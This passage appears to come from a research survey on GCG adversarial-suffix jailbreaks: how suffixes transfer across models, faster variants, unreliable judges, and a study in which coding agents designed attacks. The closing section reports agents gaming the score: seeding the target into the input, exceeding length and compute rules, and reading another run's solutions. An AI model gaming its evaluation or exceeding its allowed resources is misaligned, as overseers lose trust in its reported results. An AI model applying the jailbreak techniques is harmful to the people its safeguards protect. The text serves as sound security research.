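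Ordinary text behaves similarly. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete an average of 61% of the tokens in natural prompts without changing the model's continuation, and the last token mattered most there too. Some of what looks strange about optimised strings may therefore reflect how these models process any text.

Melamed and colleagues, in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, reached similar conclusions on 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters. A single token, usually a noun or a punctuation mark, had most of the influence in optimised prompts, which used rarer tokens than natural prompts did. A simple classifier could tell the two kinds of prompt apart from a handful of activations. In most layers, setting those activations to zero disrupted natural prompts about as much as optimised ones, although the researchers had expected the activations to matter more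 for the optimised ones. The activations that best identify an optimised prompt may therefore not be the ones that make it work.

### Instructions or surface patterns

*FlipJev*, from October 2026, gives evidence against another possible explanation, that the model reads a suffix as a disguised order. It tests Jev, a commercial model that answers a developer's fixed question about a document with probabilities instead of text. The attack's suffixes turned correct "yes" answers into "no". If Jev were obeying them, plain orders to answer "no" should work at least as well, but common injected instructions and false claims changed no correct answers in 10,240 tests.

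In a repeat test, the original suffixes changed 122 of 264 answers (46%). Deleting the word "question" from the suffixes that contained it left a success rate of 4%, although the word is not an instruction. Shuffling the tokens reduced the rate to zero. Liu, Wang and Xiao, who ran the study, conclude that the suffixes act as surface patterns, in which particular words in a particular order shift the answer regardless of any instruction they contain.

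Some of their tests don't separate the two explanations. Replacing "no" in the suffix with "yes" nearly eliminated the effect, but the correct answer was always "yes", so a model that obeyed the altered suffix would also have kept its answer. The shuffling test doesn't separate them either, because shuffling would also ruin many genuine instructions.

Two other results are more convincing. When the developer's question told Jev to ignore any instructions in the document, the suffixes succeeded more often overall, on 155 answers. The warning happened to contain words such as "question" and "label", which on some datasets completed the pattern even after the researchers had deleted "question" from the suffix. Jev also answered the same question twice within one request, once as true or false and once as a choice between options. Five of the nine suffixes affected only the true-or-false answer,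 whereas an order to answer "no" should have affected both.

The suffix's meaning still had some effect. When Jev judged whether an AI agent's actions were safe, the best suffix was a garbled note claiming that a reviewer had found no harm. It changed 9 of 30 verdicts, while neutral text of the same length had almost no effect on the scores. The search started from readable phrases and built its suffixes mostly from about 110 ordinary words, so it was likely to find strings that resemble language. Jev doesn't write answers or refusals, so GCG suffixes for chat models may work differently.

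### From small open models to large ones

The best causal evidence about suffixes comes from Gemma2-2B, which is small by current standards. Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the universality and mitigation tests on models with up to 8 billion parameters. The largest, Llama-3.1-8B, was the least typical. Plain GCG suffixes worked on only 2.1% of requests, and the mitigation removed the smallest share of successful attacks. Because the three models come from different developers, either size or training could explain the difference.

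The refusal direction has broader support, since Arditi and colleagues found it in models with up to 72 billion parameters, but they analysed a suffix's effect on it only in the smallest model they studied. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much the suffix contributes at the template tokens but leave open how that contribution relates to the refusal direction. Blocking the suffix's path in a larger model and checking whether the refusal direction returns would directly connect the two findings.

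Reasoning models are a different case because they can return to the request at any point in their long reasoning. A suffix that controls only the template tokens might stop working partway through, or it might steer the reasoning from the start. The experiments on Gemma don't show which is more likely, because Gemma gives short, direct answers. Outsiders also can't run the same tests on closed models.

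## When an attack carries over to other models

Outsiders can't compute gradients on a closed model, but they can optimise a suffix on an open model and paste it into the closed model's chat window. This often worked in 2023. Later tests found that suffixes transferred between models much less reliably, and a 2026 test on closed models from 2025 found very little transfer.

### One suffix for several requests and models

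GCG can optimise a suffix $s$ on several requests and models at once by minimising the sum of their token-forcing losses:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\sum_{m}\sum_{j} \log p_m(y_j \mid x_j, s)$$

Here $x_j$ is a request, $y_j$ is its target opening, and $p_m$ is the probability that model $m$ assigns. For example, an attacker could look for one suffix that makes two models call both grass and tomatoes blue. The sum would then have four losses, one for each pair of model and request.

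At each step, GCG takes the gradient of every loss, clips it to length 1 so that no single request or model dominates, and uses the sum of the gradients to shortlist swaps. It then tests those swaps on all the models. Suppose one swap changes the loss by −2.0 on the first model and +0.5 on the second, while another changes the losses by −0.8 and −0.9. GCG makes the second swap because its total change of −1.7 is lower than the first swap's −1.5. GCG therefore tends to reject swaps that exploit a quirk of one model.

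Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with one request and adding the next only when the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. They also used source models with the same tokenizer, since gradients from models with different vocabularies can't simply be added. The finished suffix is ordinary text, which an attacker can try on any model.

### The 2023 results

Zou and colleagues optimised two suffixes on 25 requests and two sizes of Vicuna. For a third suffix, they added two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. They then tried the suffixes on five closed models of the time, using 388 test requests. In the table, "joined" means all three suffixes end to end. In the last row, a request counts as a success if any of the three suffixes or the joined version worked.

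| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| An instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Joined | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
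| At least one of the four | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row is higher partly because it allows four tries. For PaLM 2, the researchers also sampled eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any of them succeeded. Joining the suffixes greatly raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, where the long input often produced a request for clarification.

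Longer optimisation could make transfer worse. In the run on four source models, the loss fell steeply during the first half of the search, and success on the closed models rose. In the second half, the loss fell only slightly and success on the closed models declined. Zou and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting, in which the suffix becomes tuned to details of the source models that other models don't share. Because the loss keeps falling throughout, an attacker can't use it to decide when to stop.

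### Later tests

Earlier results had also suggested that such strings transfer. Wallace and colleagues said in 2019 that their triggers did. Jones and colleagues later optimised a set of three-token prompts on GPT-2, and Zou and colleagues note that about half of them also worked on davinci-002, a larger OpenAI model.

Meade, Patel and Reddy disputed this in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), finding that such triggers did not transfer reliably between models. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025), Angell, Brinkmann and He cite this work and a study of image attacks by Schaeffer and colleagues, and describe transfer as inconsistent and unpredictable, especially to models with heavy safety training.

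*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* seems to find the opposite. It reports that GCG suffixes can transfer even when the search used only one request and one model. Among 50 suffixes found using Llama 2, the best worked on 92% of requests to Llama 2. The set also contained suffixes that worked on 86% of requests to Mistral, 56% to Vicuna and 50% to GPT-3.5-Turbo.

These figures describe the best of 50 suffixes, so a typical suffix may transfer badly, as Meade and colleagues found. An attacker who can try all 50 on the target needs only one that transfers well. The same work added a loss term that directly suppresses refusal, and the resulting suffixes succeeded on 86% of requests to GPT-3.5-Turbo, 36% to GPT-4 and 22% to GPT-4o.

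Few tests cover models from 2025 or 2026. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) tested suffixes from Llama 2 on older models: Phi-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The suffixes succeeded 9% of the time on Llama 2 and 17% on GPT-4. The paper attributes this to weaknesses that different designs share. Some of that 17% may come from requests that GPT-4 would have answered without a suffix, as it did for 8% of requests in the 2023 test.

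In the most informative recent test, Hofer and colleagues optimised injected instructions on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models without further optimisation. They counted only attacks that had worked on Qwen3-4B. Within the Qwen family, the injections succeeded roughly 22% to 36% of the time, even on a version with 235 billion parameters. On GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, they succeeded less than 2% of the time. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate was 7.7% for suffixes optimised on several tasks together and 1.9% for those optimised on a single task.

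This is good evidence that a suffix optimised on one small open model now works poorly against other developers' models. It is weaker evidence about transfer in general, because an injection is harder to achieve than a jailbreak, and Hofer and colleagues used one source model while Zou and colleagues used up to four. Optimising on several recent open models at once would be a fairer repeat of the 2023 experiment.

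Changes to the weights can also block transfer between two versions of the same model. *Snare* (2026) fine-tuned models with LoRA, which trains small additional tables of weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Suffixes found on either the original or the fine-tuned model almost never worked on the other. But this fine-tuning was meant to defend against suffix searches, so ordinary fine-tuning may reduce transfer much less.

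### Three measures of a suffix and a request

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for properties that distinguish transferable suffixes from the rest. For each of four models (Qwen 2.5 3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B), they ran GCG 100 times, with different random seeds, on each of 100 harmful requests, which produced 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tested each suffix on the other 99 requests, a total of 990,000 combinations per model. An AI model judged the answers, and its verdicts matched a human checker's on 98.65% of a sample of 2,000.

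Most of the study therefore concerns transfer between requests to the same model. It uses three measures based on the refusal direction $r$. Let $a_i$ be the model's activation at the end of request $i$, and $a_{ij}$ the activation when suffix $j$ follows the request.

- **Refusal connectivity** is $a_i \cdot r$, which measures how strongly the request alone activates the refusal direction.
- **Suffix push** is $a_i \cdot r - a_{ij} \cdot r$, the amount by which the suffix reduces that activation.
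- **Orthogonal shift** is the length of the part of $a_{ij} - a_i$ at right angles to $r$, so it measures how far the suffix moves the activation in all other directions.

Suppose $r$ is (2, 0) and a suffix moves the activation from (2.8, 0.5) to (1.2, 1.5). The refusal connectivity, which is the dot product of the activation with $r$ before the suffix is added, is 5.6. The suffix lowers this product to 2.4, so the push is 3.2. The orthogonal shift is 1.0.

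For each model, Ball and colleagues fitted one logistic regression with all three measures to predict whether a suffix would work on a request. The table gives the coefficients. Raising a measure with coefficient $b$ by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by $e^b$ when the other measures are at their averages.

| Measure | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
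| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variation explained | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

Suffix push was the best predictor on every model except Vicuna, where refusal connectivity mattered more. On Qwen, one extra standard deviation of push multiplied the odds of success by 21, which would raise a 1% chance to about 18%. Orthogonal shift mattered less, and its effect was positive on some models and negative on others. All the coefficients were statistically significant except the one for refusal connectivity on Llama 3.2.

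When Ball and colleagues tested the measures one at a time, refusal connectivity had a significant effect only on Vicuna. The difference may arise because the measures are arithmetically related. The refusal activation that remains with the suffix in place equals the connectivity minus the push, and a request with high connectivity leaves more room for a large push. The signs in the table are consistent with an attack working when little refusal activation remains.

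The similarity in meaning between the original request and a new one barely predicted whether a suffix would work on the new one. Even when Ball and colleagues measured similarity with the model's own activations, it explained less than 5% of the variation on any model. A suffix optimised for a request about one subject therefore isn't much more likely to work on another request about the same subject. Some suffixes failed on the request they were optimised for but worked on others.

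Suffix push has limited practical use as a forecast because computing it requires the target model's activations with the suffix already in place. An outsider therefore can't use it to choose a suffix for a closed model. It is also so close to the refusal being predicted that a strong correlation is unsurprising.

Ball and colleagues therefore tried to change the measures directly, with modest results. They used Vicuna to write ten rephrasings of each request. Attacks succeeded more often on rephrasings with lower refusal connectivity, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. They also added a reward for suffix push to GCG's loss on Llama 3.2. At the best of six settings, success rose from 1.4% to 2.1% of 40,000 combinations, but it fell to about 1% when the reward was too large. Rewarding orthogonal shift raised success from 1.5% to 2.7% in a smaller test. Picking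 the best of six settings on the same data probably exaggerates both gains.

They also tested transfer between Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, which was harder to attack, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama 3.2. This may mean that suffixes optimised on a resistant model transfer better, or only that Qwen is a weak target, since it was the easiest of the four models to attack with its own suffixes. *Snare* gives some support for an effect of the source model, since suffixes from Llama 3 8B transferred best to other designs among the three source models it compared.

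### Why attacks transfer between models

Models that learn from the same data may pick up the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that image classifiers rely on features that help predict the label but that tiny changes can disrupt. They also argued that different networks learn many of the same features. The triggers that Wallace and colleagues found fit this explanation, because the models they attacked had all trained on the same dataset.

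Shared training data can't be enough to make an attack transfer, though. In the regression experiments of Anwar and colleagues, attacks transferred less well between deeper models, even when the models differed only in their random seed. Suffixes optimized on Qwen also rarely work on GPT-5, even though current chat models learn from much of the same web text.

Zou and colleagues proposed a narrower explanation for their results. Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, so it is in some sense a copy of GPT-3.5. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and researchers already knew that attacks on image classifiers transfer well between a model and its distilled copy. This would explain why GPT-3.5 was the easiest target. In another test, suffixes from LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's answers had the highest average success on closed models. But the attacks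 also succeeded on 66% of requests to PaLM 2, which had not supplied Vicuna's training data.

Angell and colleagues tested whether transfer depends on how similarly two models represent text. They ran 10,000 harmless prompts through 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they listed the 100 nearest neighbours of every prompt, meaning the other prompts with the closest activations. The similarity of two models is the number of prompt pairs on both models' lists, divided by the number on at least one. If two models share 50 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt, their similarity is 50/150, or about 0.33.

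They then applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and sampled ten answers to each prompt from every model. They measured an attack's strength by the average score of its ten answers on the source model, and counted the attack as successful on the target model if the best of its ten answers there scored at least 0.5. Strength on the source predicted success on the target fairly well for every pair of very similar models, but the prediction ranged from good to poor for less similar pairs. This relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

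Similar models often also share a developer and training data, so this correlation doesn't prove that representations are the cause. Angell and colleagues therefore made models more similar by distillation, which is close to the experiment Zou and colleagues had called for. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained a student model on a teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also trained it on its own refusals of harmful requests, so that the student would keep refusing them.

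With Gemma 2 27B as teacher and Qwen 2.5 14B as student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, and it rose by 0.10 to 0.12 for the other pairs. Attacks that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher. This held for the known jailbreaks and for GCG suffixes optimised on the student, at every level of strength tested. The teacher never supplied an answer to a harmful request, so a student can come to share its teacher's weaknesses without seeing how the teacher handles such requests.

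The experiment strongly supports distillation as a cause of transfer. It is less certain that distillation works by making the models' representations similar, because a student also learns the teacher's style and the phrases it uses often. Similarity rose early in training and then levelled off, and the gains in transfer did not follow the same pattern. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at only one layer. Testing each student's suffixes on models other than its teacher would help to show whether the gain depends on similarity to the teacher in particular.

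### A model that doesn't write from left to right

Nearly all this research concerns models that generate one token at a time. A diffusion language model starts with an answer that is all blanks and fills in many of them at each step, in random order. Each token can therefore depend on tokens to its right as well as to its left. Neyroud and Corley (2026) tried GCG on LLaDA, an open diffusion model, in *GCG Attack on a Diffusion LLM*.

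GCG's loss is harder to compute for LLaDA than for an ordinary model, where it takes a single run. For LLaDA, the attacker blanks out random parts of the target, measures how well the model restores them, and averages over many repetitions. LLaDA's developers recommend 128 repetitions, each requiring one run of the model, though Neyroud and Corley found that using fewer did not make the loss any noisier.

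One study compared three attacks on LLaDA, using 50 harmful requests that its base version did not answer. The first attack replaced tokens in the request itself, the second optimised a 20-token suffix from scratch, and the third started from a suffix optimised on Qwen 2.5, which generates text from left to right. Changing the request worked far better than adding either kind of suffix. Both suffix attacks largely failed, often producing repetitive, unrelated or meaningless output.

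The loss was also a poor predictor of whether a prompt would work. It fluctuated during the search, and in one set of ten edited requests, the only one that worked had the third-highest loss. Some searches found a working prompt and then moved on to one that failed.

These failures don't show that diffusion models resist suffixes. The search from scratch tested at most 1,920 candidates per request, less than 1% of the 256,000 in the 2023 experiments. The Qwen suffixes came from a similarly short search and may not have worked well on Qwen either. The attack that replaced words in the request also had an advantage, because the researchers checked the model's answer to every candidate, but checked only the suffixes with a promising loss. Replacing words in a request can change what it asks for, so an answer to the edited version may not be what the attacker wanted.

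## Faster and stronger attacks, compared on equal terms

GCG uses nearly all its compute to test candidate swaps. Since 2023, researchers have published more than a dozen variants designed to test swaps with less compute or choose better candidates, and most of the papers report faster searches or higher success rates. A 2026 comparison that gave every method the same compute confirmed only some of these gains, and plain GCG with tuned settings did about as well as the best variant with its published settings.

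### Changing the gradient

GCG computes a new gradient at every step and discards the previous one. Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, keep a running average instead, and call the result MAC:

$$g \leftarrow \mu\, g + (1-\mu)\, g_t$$

With $\mu = 0.6$, the newest gradient gets 40% of the weight, the one before it 24%, and the one before that 14%. In tests of only 20 steps, this setting raised the success rate on single requests to Vicuna from 75.0% to 76.0%, a difference no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

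Momentum produced a larger gain when a single suffix was optimised on 20 requests and tested on 100, raising average success from 38.1% to 48.6%. This search takes the requests one at a time, and momentum combines their gradients in a running average. But Zou and colleagues' original version already summed the gradients of several requests, so momentum may partly restore what this baseline left out. The 10.5-point gain is also uncertain because the standard deviation across the five runs was 9 points without momentum and 15 with it.

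LSGM, another 2024 method, deliberately distorts the gradient. *Claudini* (2026), the comparison mentioned above, describes how it works. Because each block adds its output to the residual stream, a small change in the stream is, in one dimension, multiplied by $1 + f'$ as it passes a block, where $f'$ is the block's own response. Over two blocks this gives

$$(1+f_1')(1+f_2') = 1 + f_1' + f_2' + f_1' f_2'.$$

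When computing the gradient, LSGM multiplies each $f'$ by a factor below 1 (0.5 by default). At 0.5, the direct route along the stream keeps its full weight, a route through one block keeps half, and a route through ten blocks keeps about a thousandth. GCG still tests the shortlisted swaps on the unaltered model, so the distorted gradient affects only which swaps are shortlisted. LSGM may help because the effect of a token swap is hardest to predict along routes through many blocks, but that is a guess.

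*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* skips the backward pass by fitting a linear formula that predicts the gradient from a middle layer's activations. For one-step attacks on the embeddings of Qwen3-4B, this raised the speed from 5.1 to 60.5 attacks per second and lowered the success rate from 12.6% to 6.8%, so successful attacks per second rose about sixfold. The same method can save GCG very little compute, because each GCG step needs 513 forward passes and only one backward pass. That backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, or less than half a percent of the total.

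### Cheaper tests and better candidates

Probe sampling reduces the computation needed to test candidates. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-2, a much smaller model than the target, to compute the loss of all 512 candidates. The target model computes the loss of a small random sample of them, and the method scores how well the two models' rankings of the sample agree. This score, $\alpha$, runs from 0 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The target model then tests only GPT-2's best $(1-\alpha) \times 512/8$ candidates, which is 32 if the rankings are unrelated ($\alpha = 0.5$) and about 6 if $\alpha = 0.9$.

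Zhao and colleagues report that probe sampling, which screens candidates with a second model, makes GCG's steps 3.5 times as fast on Llama-2-7B-Chat and raises its success rate from 69% to 81%. When Li and colleagues re-tested probe sampling for their work on Faster-GCG, it cut the time per search from 49 minutes to 12, but the success rate fell from 65.5% to 56.8%. Plain GCG with a batch of 64 candidates took 7 minutes and reached 58.2%, so testing fewer candidates worked at least as well as screening them.

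Faster-GCG adds the penalty on distant embeddings, draws more often from the top of the shortlist, and keeps a record of tested suffixes. Together, these changes raised success on Llama 2 from 58.2% to 66.0% with a batch of 64. Without the record, the other two changes reached only 42.2%, probably because a search that favours the top of its shortlist keeps proposing the same few swaps.

TAO corrects the estimate's bias towards long steps in poor directions. It first keeps the tokens whose step lines up best with the gradient, then favours longer steps among them. Its full version also has a loss that pushes the model away from refusals.

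I-GCG, a 2024 method by Jia and colleagues, makes several swaps at once. If the best three single swaps are at positions 4, 9 and 15, it tests the first alone, the first two together and all three together, then keeps the version with the lowest loss. This takes only a few extra runs per step. Li and colleagues, who studied GCG's index gradients, tested this update on 50 requests and found that it raised success on Llama 2 from 54% to 72%. Their own method, MAGIC, reached 74%. It changes only tokens whose own gradient entry is positive, and when there are nine such tokens, it changes three at a time.

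The full I-GCG also rewords the target and starts from a suffix that worked on an easier request. In the Faster-GCG re-test, I-GCG succeeded on 89.6% of requests to Llama 2, compared with 58.2% for GCG, but did worse than GCG on all four other models. On Qwen3.5-4B, for example, it succeeded on 58.2% of requests, compared with 77.9% for GCG. Its searches on Llama 2 began at a loss of 0.567, not far above the 0.350 at which GCG's searches ended, so a good starting suffix probably explains much of its success there.

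In that re-test, the average success rates across the five models were 64.8% for I-GCG, 65.8% for GCG, 66.7% for TAO and 69.5% for Faster-GCG. The 78.1% in Li and colleagues' abstract is for a version of Faster-GCG with 40 attack tokens instead of 20.

Long documents slow the search because every test has to process the whole text. *FlashRT* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reuses most tokens' stored results from the previous best version and recomputes only a selected subset for each candidate. It also computes the gradient from a shortened document. These changes make searches two to seven times as fast as nanoGCG, a common implementation of GCG. On one set of long stories, the time fell from 46 to 17 minutes and the memory from 165 to 54 gigabytes.

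### Where the tokens go

GCG normally adds all its tokens after the request. *SlotGCG* (Jeong, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) spreads 20 tokens over several gaps between the request's words. To choose the gaps, it puts a test token in every gap, runs the model once, and measures how much attention each test token receives from the template tokens before the answer. Gaps whose test tokens receive more attention get more attack tokens.

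This raised GCG's success rate from 52% to 80% on Llama-2-7B and from 56% to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. It made no difference on Mistral or Qwen 2.5, and on Vicuna the gain was 6 points, or three requests out of 50. For each of 50 requests, Jeong and colleagues also inserted five tokens into each gap in turn and ran a short search. The end of the request never gave the lowest loss. But each request had a dozen or more gaps, so any particular gap would rarely give the lowest loss. The result therefore shows that better positions exist, but not that the end is an especially bad one.

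*Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) compared only two positions for the adversarial tokens, before and after the request. Attacks on Qwen 2.5 succeeded more often with the tokens before the request (60% against 45%), and attacks on Mistral with the tokens after it (94% against 71%). On Llama 2, Vicuna and an older DeepSeek model, the usual position after the request worked better by 1 to 8 points. Carlini and colleagues' much larger gap came from a weaker search on another model. The paper also moved finished tokens to the other position and counted a success if either position worked. This raised some success rates considerably, to 99% on Vicuna, but it gives the attacker two tries.

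### Why published success rates don't compare

The table lists success rates for the same attack, plain GCG, on the same model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. AdvBench is the set of requests that Zou and colleagues published with GCG.

| Study | Requests | Judge | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 100 from AdvBench | List of refusal phrases | 69% |
| Li and colleagues (Faster-GCG) | 100 from JailbreakBench | Average score from two AI judges, best of ten suffixes | 65.5% |
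| Zou and colleagues | 100 from AdvBench | Any real attempt to comply | 56% |
| Li and colleagues (MAGIC) | 50 from AdvBench | Refusal phrases, then GPT-3.5, then people | 54% |
| Jeong and colleagues | 50 from AdvBench | Refusal phrases, then GPT-4, then people | 52% |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | 100 from AdvBench | GPT-4 | 40% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 50 highly harmful requests | AI judge with a strict standard | 13% |

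The range is wider than any gain reported for a successor on this model. When a paper's own 74% appears next to another paper's 56%, the difference may therefore come from the judges rather than the attacks.

Compute differs just as much. Zhang and Wei ran 20 steps with a batch of 256, or 5,120 tests per search, while the MAGIC experiments allowed up to 512,000. Suffix length also matters, as Zhu and colleagues' results for 20 and 40 tokens show. Researchers also tend to tune their own method and leave GCG at its default settings. The name "I-GCG" is also ambiguous, since *Claudini* uses it for the work that introduced LSGM and Jeong and colleagues use it for MAGIC.

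Three benchmarks from 2024 were meant to reduce the confusion. JailbreakBench supplies 100 harmful requests with target openings. HarmBench supplies a larger set and a yes-or-no classifier for judging answers. StrongREJECT grades how harmful an answer is and uses a stricter standard for success. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) compared the HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges on ten attacks and 25 models. StrongREJECT consistently gave lower success rates, as expected, but the gap varied with the model and the attack. No fixed correction can therefore convert one judge's results into the other's, and the ranking of two attacks may reverse when the judge changes.

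Both judges can also be wrong. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of answers could raise the share of harmful ones a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. Such errors make a model look safer than it is. Lists of refusal phrases often make a model look less safe than it is. By that measure, Mistral's answers to 42.5% of Zhang and Wei's requests counted as successful attacks even though no attack was used.

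*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared AI judges' verdicts with people's and found that, on the unusual text that attacks produce, the judges did no better on average than a coin flip. It attributes part of the reported success of best-of-N, an attack that tries many random variations of a prompt, to judges' mistakes. This is plausible because even rare mistakes add up over many tries. If a judge mistakes 2% of refusals for successful attacks and its errors are independent, an attacker who makes 100 tries per request will appear to succeed on 87% of requests, even if the model always refuses. Judges can do much better in other settings, and the one that Ball and colleagues used almost always agreed with a person. But when most attacks fail, a judge can reach high agreement largely by recognising plain refusals.

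### More than 30 methods on one budget

*Claudini* implements 33 attacks and compares them without a judge. Each attack has the same task of finding a 15-token input that makes a model print ten random tokens. The model receives only this input and the chat template. *Claudini* removes the parts of attacks that make sense only for jailbreaks, such as penalties for refusals, and uses the plain token-forcing loss. A random target has no pattern to exploit, and a model that has started printing it won't finish it unaided, whereas it might finish a helpful answer. Solutions should exist, because 15 tokens have room for the ten target tokens and an instruction to repeat them.

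Every search had a budget of $10^{17}$ arithmetic operations. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, and a backward pass takes twice as many. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 25 tokens, a forward pass takes about $3.5 \times 10^{11}$ operations, so the budget allows nearly 290,000 forward passes, or somewhat fewer when the template's tokens are included. That is close to the 256,000 tests in a standard GCG search.

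The researchers then tuned 25 of the methods with Optuna, a program that searches for good settings, giving each method 100 trials on Qwen-2.5-7B. The table shows the average loss on new targets across five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Lower is better, and a dash means the study reports no result.

| Method | Published settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| LSGM | 3.23 | 2.97 |
| TAO | 3.26 | 3.46 |
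| LSGM with LILA, an extra loss on middle layers | 3.43 | 2.51 |
| MAC (momentum) | 3.85 | 2.74 |
| Merged swaps, from I-GCG | 3.88 | 3.20 |
| Probe sampling | 4.10 | – |
| GCG | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| PGD | 4.44 | – |
| ADC | 4.47 | 6.03 |
| MAGIC | 5.18 | 4.56 |
| Faster-GCG | 10.83 | – |

Losses often varied by a point or more from one target to the next, so small gaps in the table mean little. Even so, tuning improved plain GCG by about as much as the best published change did. Some changes still help after tuning, especially momentum and the combination of LSGM and LILA. Tuning can also overfit. The settings chosen for ADC lowered its loss on Qwen from 8.62 to 5.24 but raised it on Llama 2 from 6.63 to 10.89.

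Faster-GCG's poor result contradicts Li and colleagues, who found it better than GCG on all five models they tested. *Claudini* cites the 2024 version of the method, while Li and colleagues' results come from a 2026 revision, and the method's performance clearly depends on its details. The task is also different, because *Claudini* uses random targets. These remove the main advantage of methods that rely on a judge or on the words of a request, and *Claudini* warns that a low rank on this task doesn't make a method weak at jailbreaking.

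### Coding agents as attack designers

In the second half of the study, the researchers used coding agents, language models that write and run programs on their own, to search for better methods. In the main run, Claude Opus 4.6 had access to all 33 attacks and their results. It repeatedly proposed a new method, wrote the code, ran it on five random targets and used the result to plan the next attempt. During the 100 experiments, the researchers switched the target model from Qwen-2.5-7B to Llama-2-7B and then to Gemma-7B, each time after progress stalled.

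The agent's sixth method beat everything Optuna had found, and its 82nd reached a loss of 0.26 on new targets for Qwen-2.5-7B. The study compares this with 2.45 for tuned LSGM, but the fairer comparison is with tuned LSGM with LILA, which its fuller table lists at 2.24. If the reported losses are averaged over the ten target tokens, as in the printed algorithms, a loss of 0.26 corresponds to a typical probability of 77% per token, and 2.24 to 11%.

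The lead was smaller when averaged across all five models, with a loss of 1.85 compared with 2.51 for the best tuned baseline. On Llama 2, the agent's method did worse than even untuned GCG (4.49 against 4.15), although the agent had worked on that model. On Llama-3-8B, which the agent had never used, its method had a loss of 0.77, compared with 2.01 for the best tuned baseline.

The researchers also tried the methods on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injected instructions. They inserted an instruction to print "Hacked" into a document, followed by 20 optimised tokens, and counted how often the model printed it instead of doing what the user had asked. The agent's method succeeded in all 50 cases, and the best tuned baseline in 82%. The agent had never worked on this model or on prompt injection, so its method evidently did more than exploit quirks of the random-token task.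 But the experiment fed tokens directly into the model. Some of the strings would turn into different tokens if an attacker typed them as text, so the success rate through an ordinary text box could be lower.

Nearly everything in the winning method came from earlier work. It combines ADC, which optimises mixtures of tokens, with a mild form of LSGM. It also sums the losses of its parallel searches instead of averaging them, so the best step size no longer depends on the number of searches. The study gives the settings for a closely related version, version 63, which has the same effective step size as ADC but runs 6 parallel searches instead of 16, so each search gets more steps from the same budget. On the agent's own targets, summing without LSGM gave a loss of 9.1, while ADC with LSGM reached 0.54 after tuning, which suggests that LSGM made most of the difference. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight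 Chinese model, arrived at the same combination in a separate run and reached a loss of 0.24 on new targets.

The agent's new ideas were ways to escape dead ends. One version replaced some tokens at random when a search had made no progress for a set number of steps, and another first returned to the best mixture found so far. On the agent's own targets, these versions reached losses of 0.37 and 0.90, compared with 0.12 for the winning recombination. The researchers say they saw no fundamentally new algorithm. They suspect their set-up is partly responsible, because the agent could learn only from complete attack runs, whereas a person would also examine what happens during a run.

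Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both did much worse without access to earlier methods. When Opus 4.6 started with only GCG and an internet connection, its best loss was 2.12 instead of 0.12, even though it found probe sampling online and downloaded a small model to use with it. GPT-5.5's loss rose from 1.06 with the full library to 6.03 without it, mostly because it kept adjusting GCG's settings.

### How the agents gamed the score

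Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found a shortcut. The input had room for 15 tokens and the target had ten, so the agent put the target into the starting input, where the model could copy it. This gave a loss of 0.04 on new targets, the lowest any agent reached on Qwen, but did not improve the search. The researchers told the agent to stop using the trick and left that version out of the main comparison.

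In another run, Opus 4.6 stopped finding real improvements after about 95 versions and began exploiting the scoring procedure. It made the suffix longer than the rules allowed, tried many random seeds and kept the best result, and got around the compute limit by starting each search from the previous search's best suffix. The reported loss on the training example fell sharply, but the gains did not carry over to new requests.

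GPT-5.5 also took a shortcut in the run that started from GCG alone. It found that a Claude run was using the same processors, read that run's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the GPT-5.5 run and resumed it from an earlier point.

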